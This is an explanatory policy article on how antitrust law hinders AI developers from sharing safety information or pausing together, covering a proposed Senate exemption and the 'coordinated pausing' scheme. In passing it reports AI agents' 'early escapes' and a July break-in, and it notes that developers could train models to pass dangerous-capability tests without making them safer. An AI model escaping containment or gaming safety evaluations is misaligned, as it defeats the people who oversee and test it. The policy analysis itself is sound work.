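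Uncertainty about antitrust law can prevent even cooperation that is probably legal. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, regulators withdrew their general guidelines for collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into replacing them only in February 2026. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a main reason for not working together more. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests left out unreleased models, the ones rivals would most want to know about after July. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may explain the omission.

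Antitrust law can't explain all of the reluctance. A Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also matter, and its writers had helped shape a proposed exemption. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in September that the company's talks with Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver, although Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Both may be right, because the talks reportedly concerned safety cooperation in general, while Amodei also wanted developers to slow down together.

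### The proposed exemption

Felstead suggests that regulators could explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. Congress could also create safe harbours for safety work, perhaps copying the existing exemption for cybersecurity, as Felstead proposed in Lawfare in March. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when models cross set capability thresholds, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy, but Felstead considers this the least likely remedy in the near term. Felstead opposes any general antitrust exemption for AI companies.

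New antitrust guidance would help, but it could not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. In cybersecurity, for example, federal regulators announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed a specific exemption 20 months later.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff want to do the same for AI. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to deal with listed risks, including the theft of models by China and systems that people can no longer contain or shut down. "Assistance" includes staff, hardware and other resources, so the bill would cover many joint safety projects as well as warnings. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit training, testing or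 release, if the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing.

The safeguards are strict. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any purpose other than safety was insubstantial. That could be difficult after an incident, when a delay may also protect a company's reputation or give it time to catch up with competitors. The government could still go to court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

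The notices to the Justice Department would be secret, so outsiders, including smaller rivals, could not check what the leaders had agreed. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission as well. An American exemption would give no protection in the European Union, which has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition.

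The bill's supporters include Google and AI safety groups. Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI gives a different reason for the bill, that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If the bill passed and developers still shared little, that would suggest antitrust law had been only a minor obstacle to sharing.

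The exemption was not yet law by 4 December. Senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that negotiators expected to release the final defence package within days. No published report appears to confirm that the package includes the exemption.

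The 2015 protection for sharing information about cyber threats expires on 11 December, and the same package may determine whether Congress renews it. The House version would extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Without renewal, developers would lose their clearest permission to share this information.

### Coordinated pausing

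Even with legal permission, developers would need to agree on when to stop. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a scheme in which one company's finding triggers a response from the rest.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and pauses work on similar models.
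3. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models too.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards. The others strengthen their own where necessary.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step reduces what a developer loses by being honest. A developer with a three-month lead would see it fall to one month if it paused alone for two months, but would keep the full lead if everyone paused. Investors also have less reason to move their money, since the other leading developers have stopped as well.

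There are four versions, which differ in who makes developers comply. The last column follows Felstead's analysis.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Low |
| Agreement between developers | The developers, through contractual penalties | High |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement, but substantial |
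| Legal requirement | A regulator | Largely removed |

Alaga and Schuett favour a common auditor as a realistic compromise, and eventually a legal requirement. OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026 resembles the triggers they had in mind. Under their scheme, it could have led other developers to pause work on similar models. Instead, OpenAI alone stopped some training. The July break-in fits the scheme less well, because a failed test triggers the pause, and OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' early escapes but hadn't treated them as failures.

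Someone would have to decide what counts as a failed test and as a similar model, which Alaga and Schuett leave open, and developers could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the definitions. A developer might report a false danger to hold back its rivals if it is leading, or to gain time if it is behind. Publishing how evaluators run the tests and protecting whistleblowers would make false reports harder. Developers could also train models to pass the tests without making them safer, though evaluators could counter that by keeping some test questions secret.

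A company might break an agreement and pay the penalty if that were profitable, so penalties would have to grow with revenue. Developers could also keep improving their methods on smaller models during a pause, then make a sudden leap when it ended. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That judgement is out of date now that the lead over Chinese companies is a few months.

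Antitrust law further complicates the versions that rely on private agreements. To trust a pause, developers need firm commitments, prompt warnings, checks on one another and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also help to prove that competitors have an agreement. In June, before the break-in, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under current law, its lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing the agreement that would make this offer believable.
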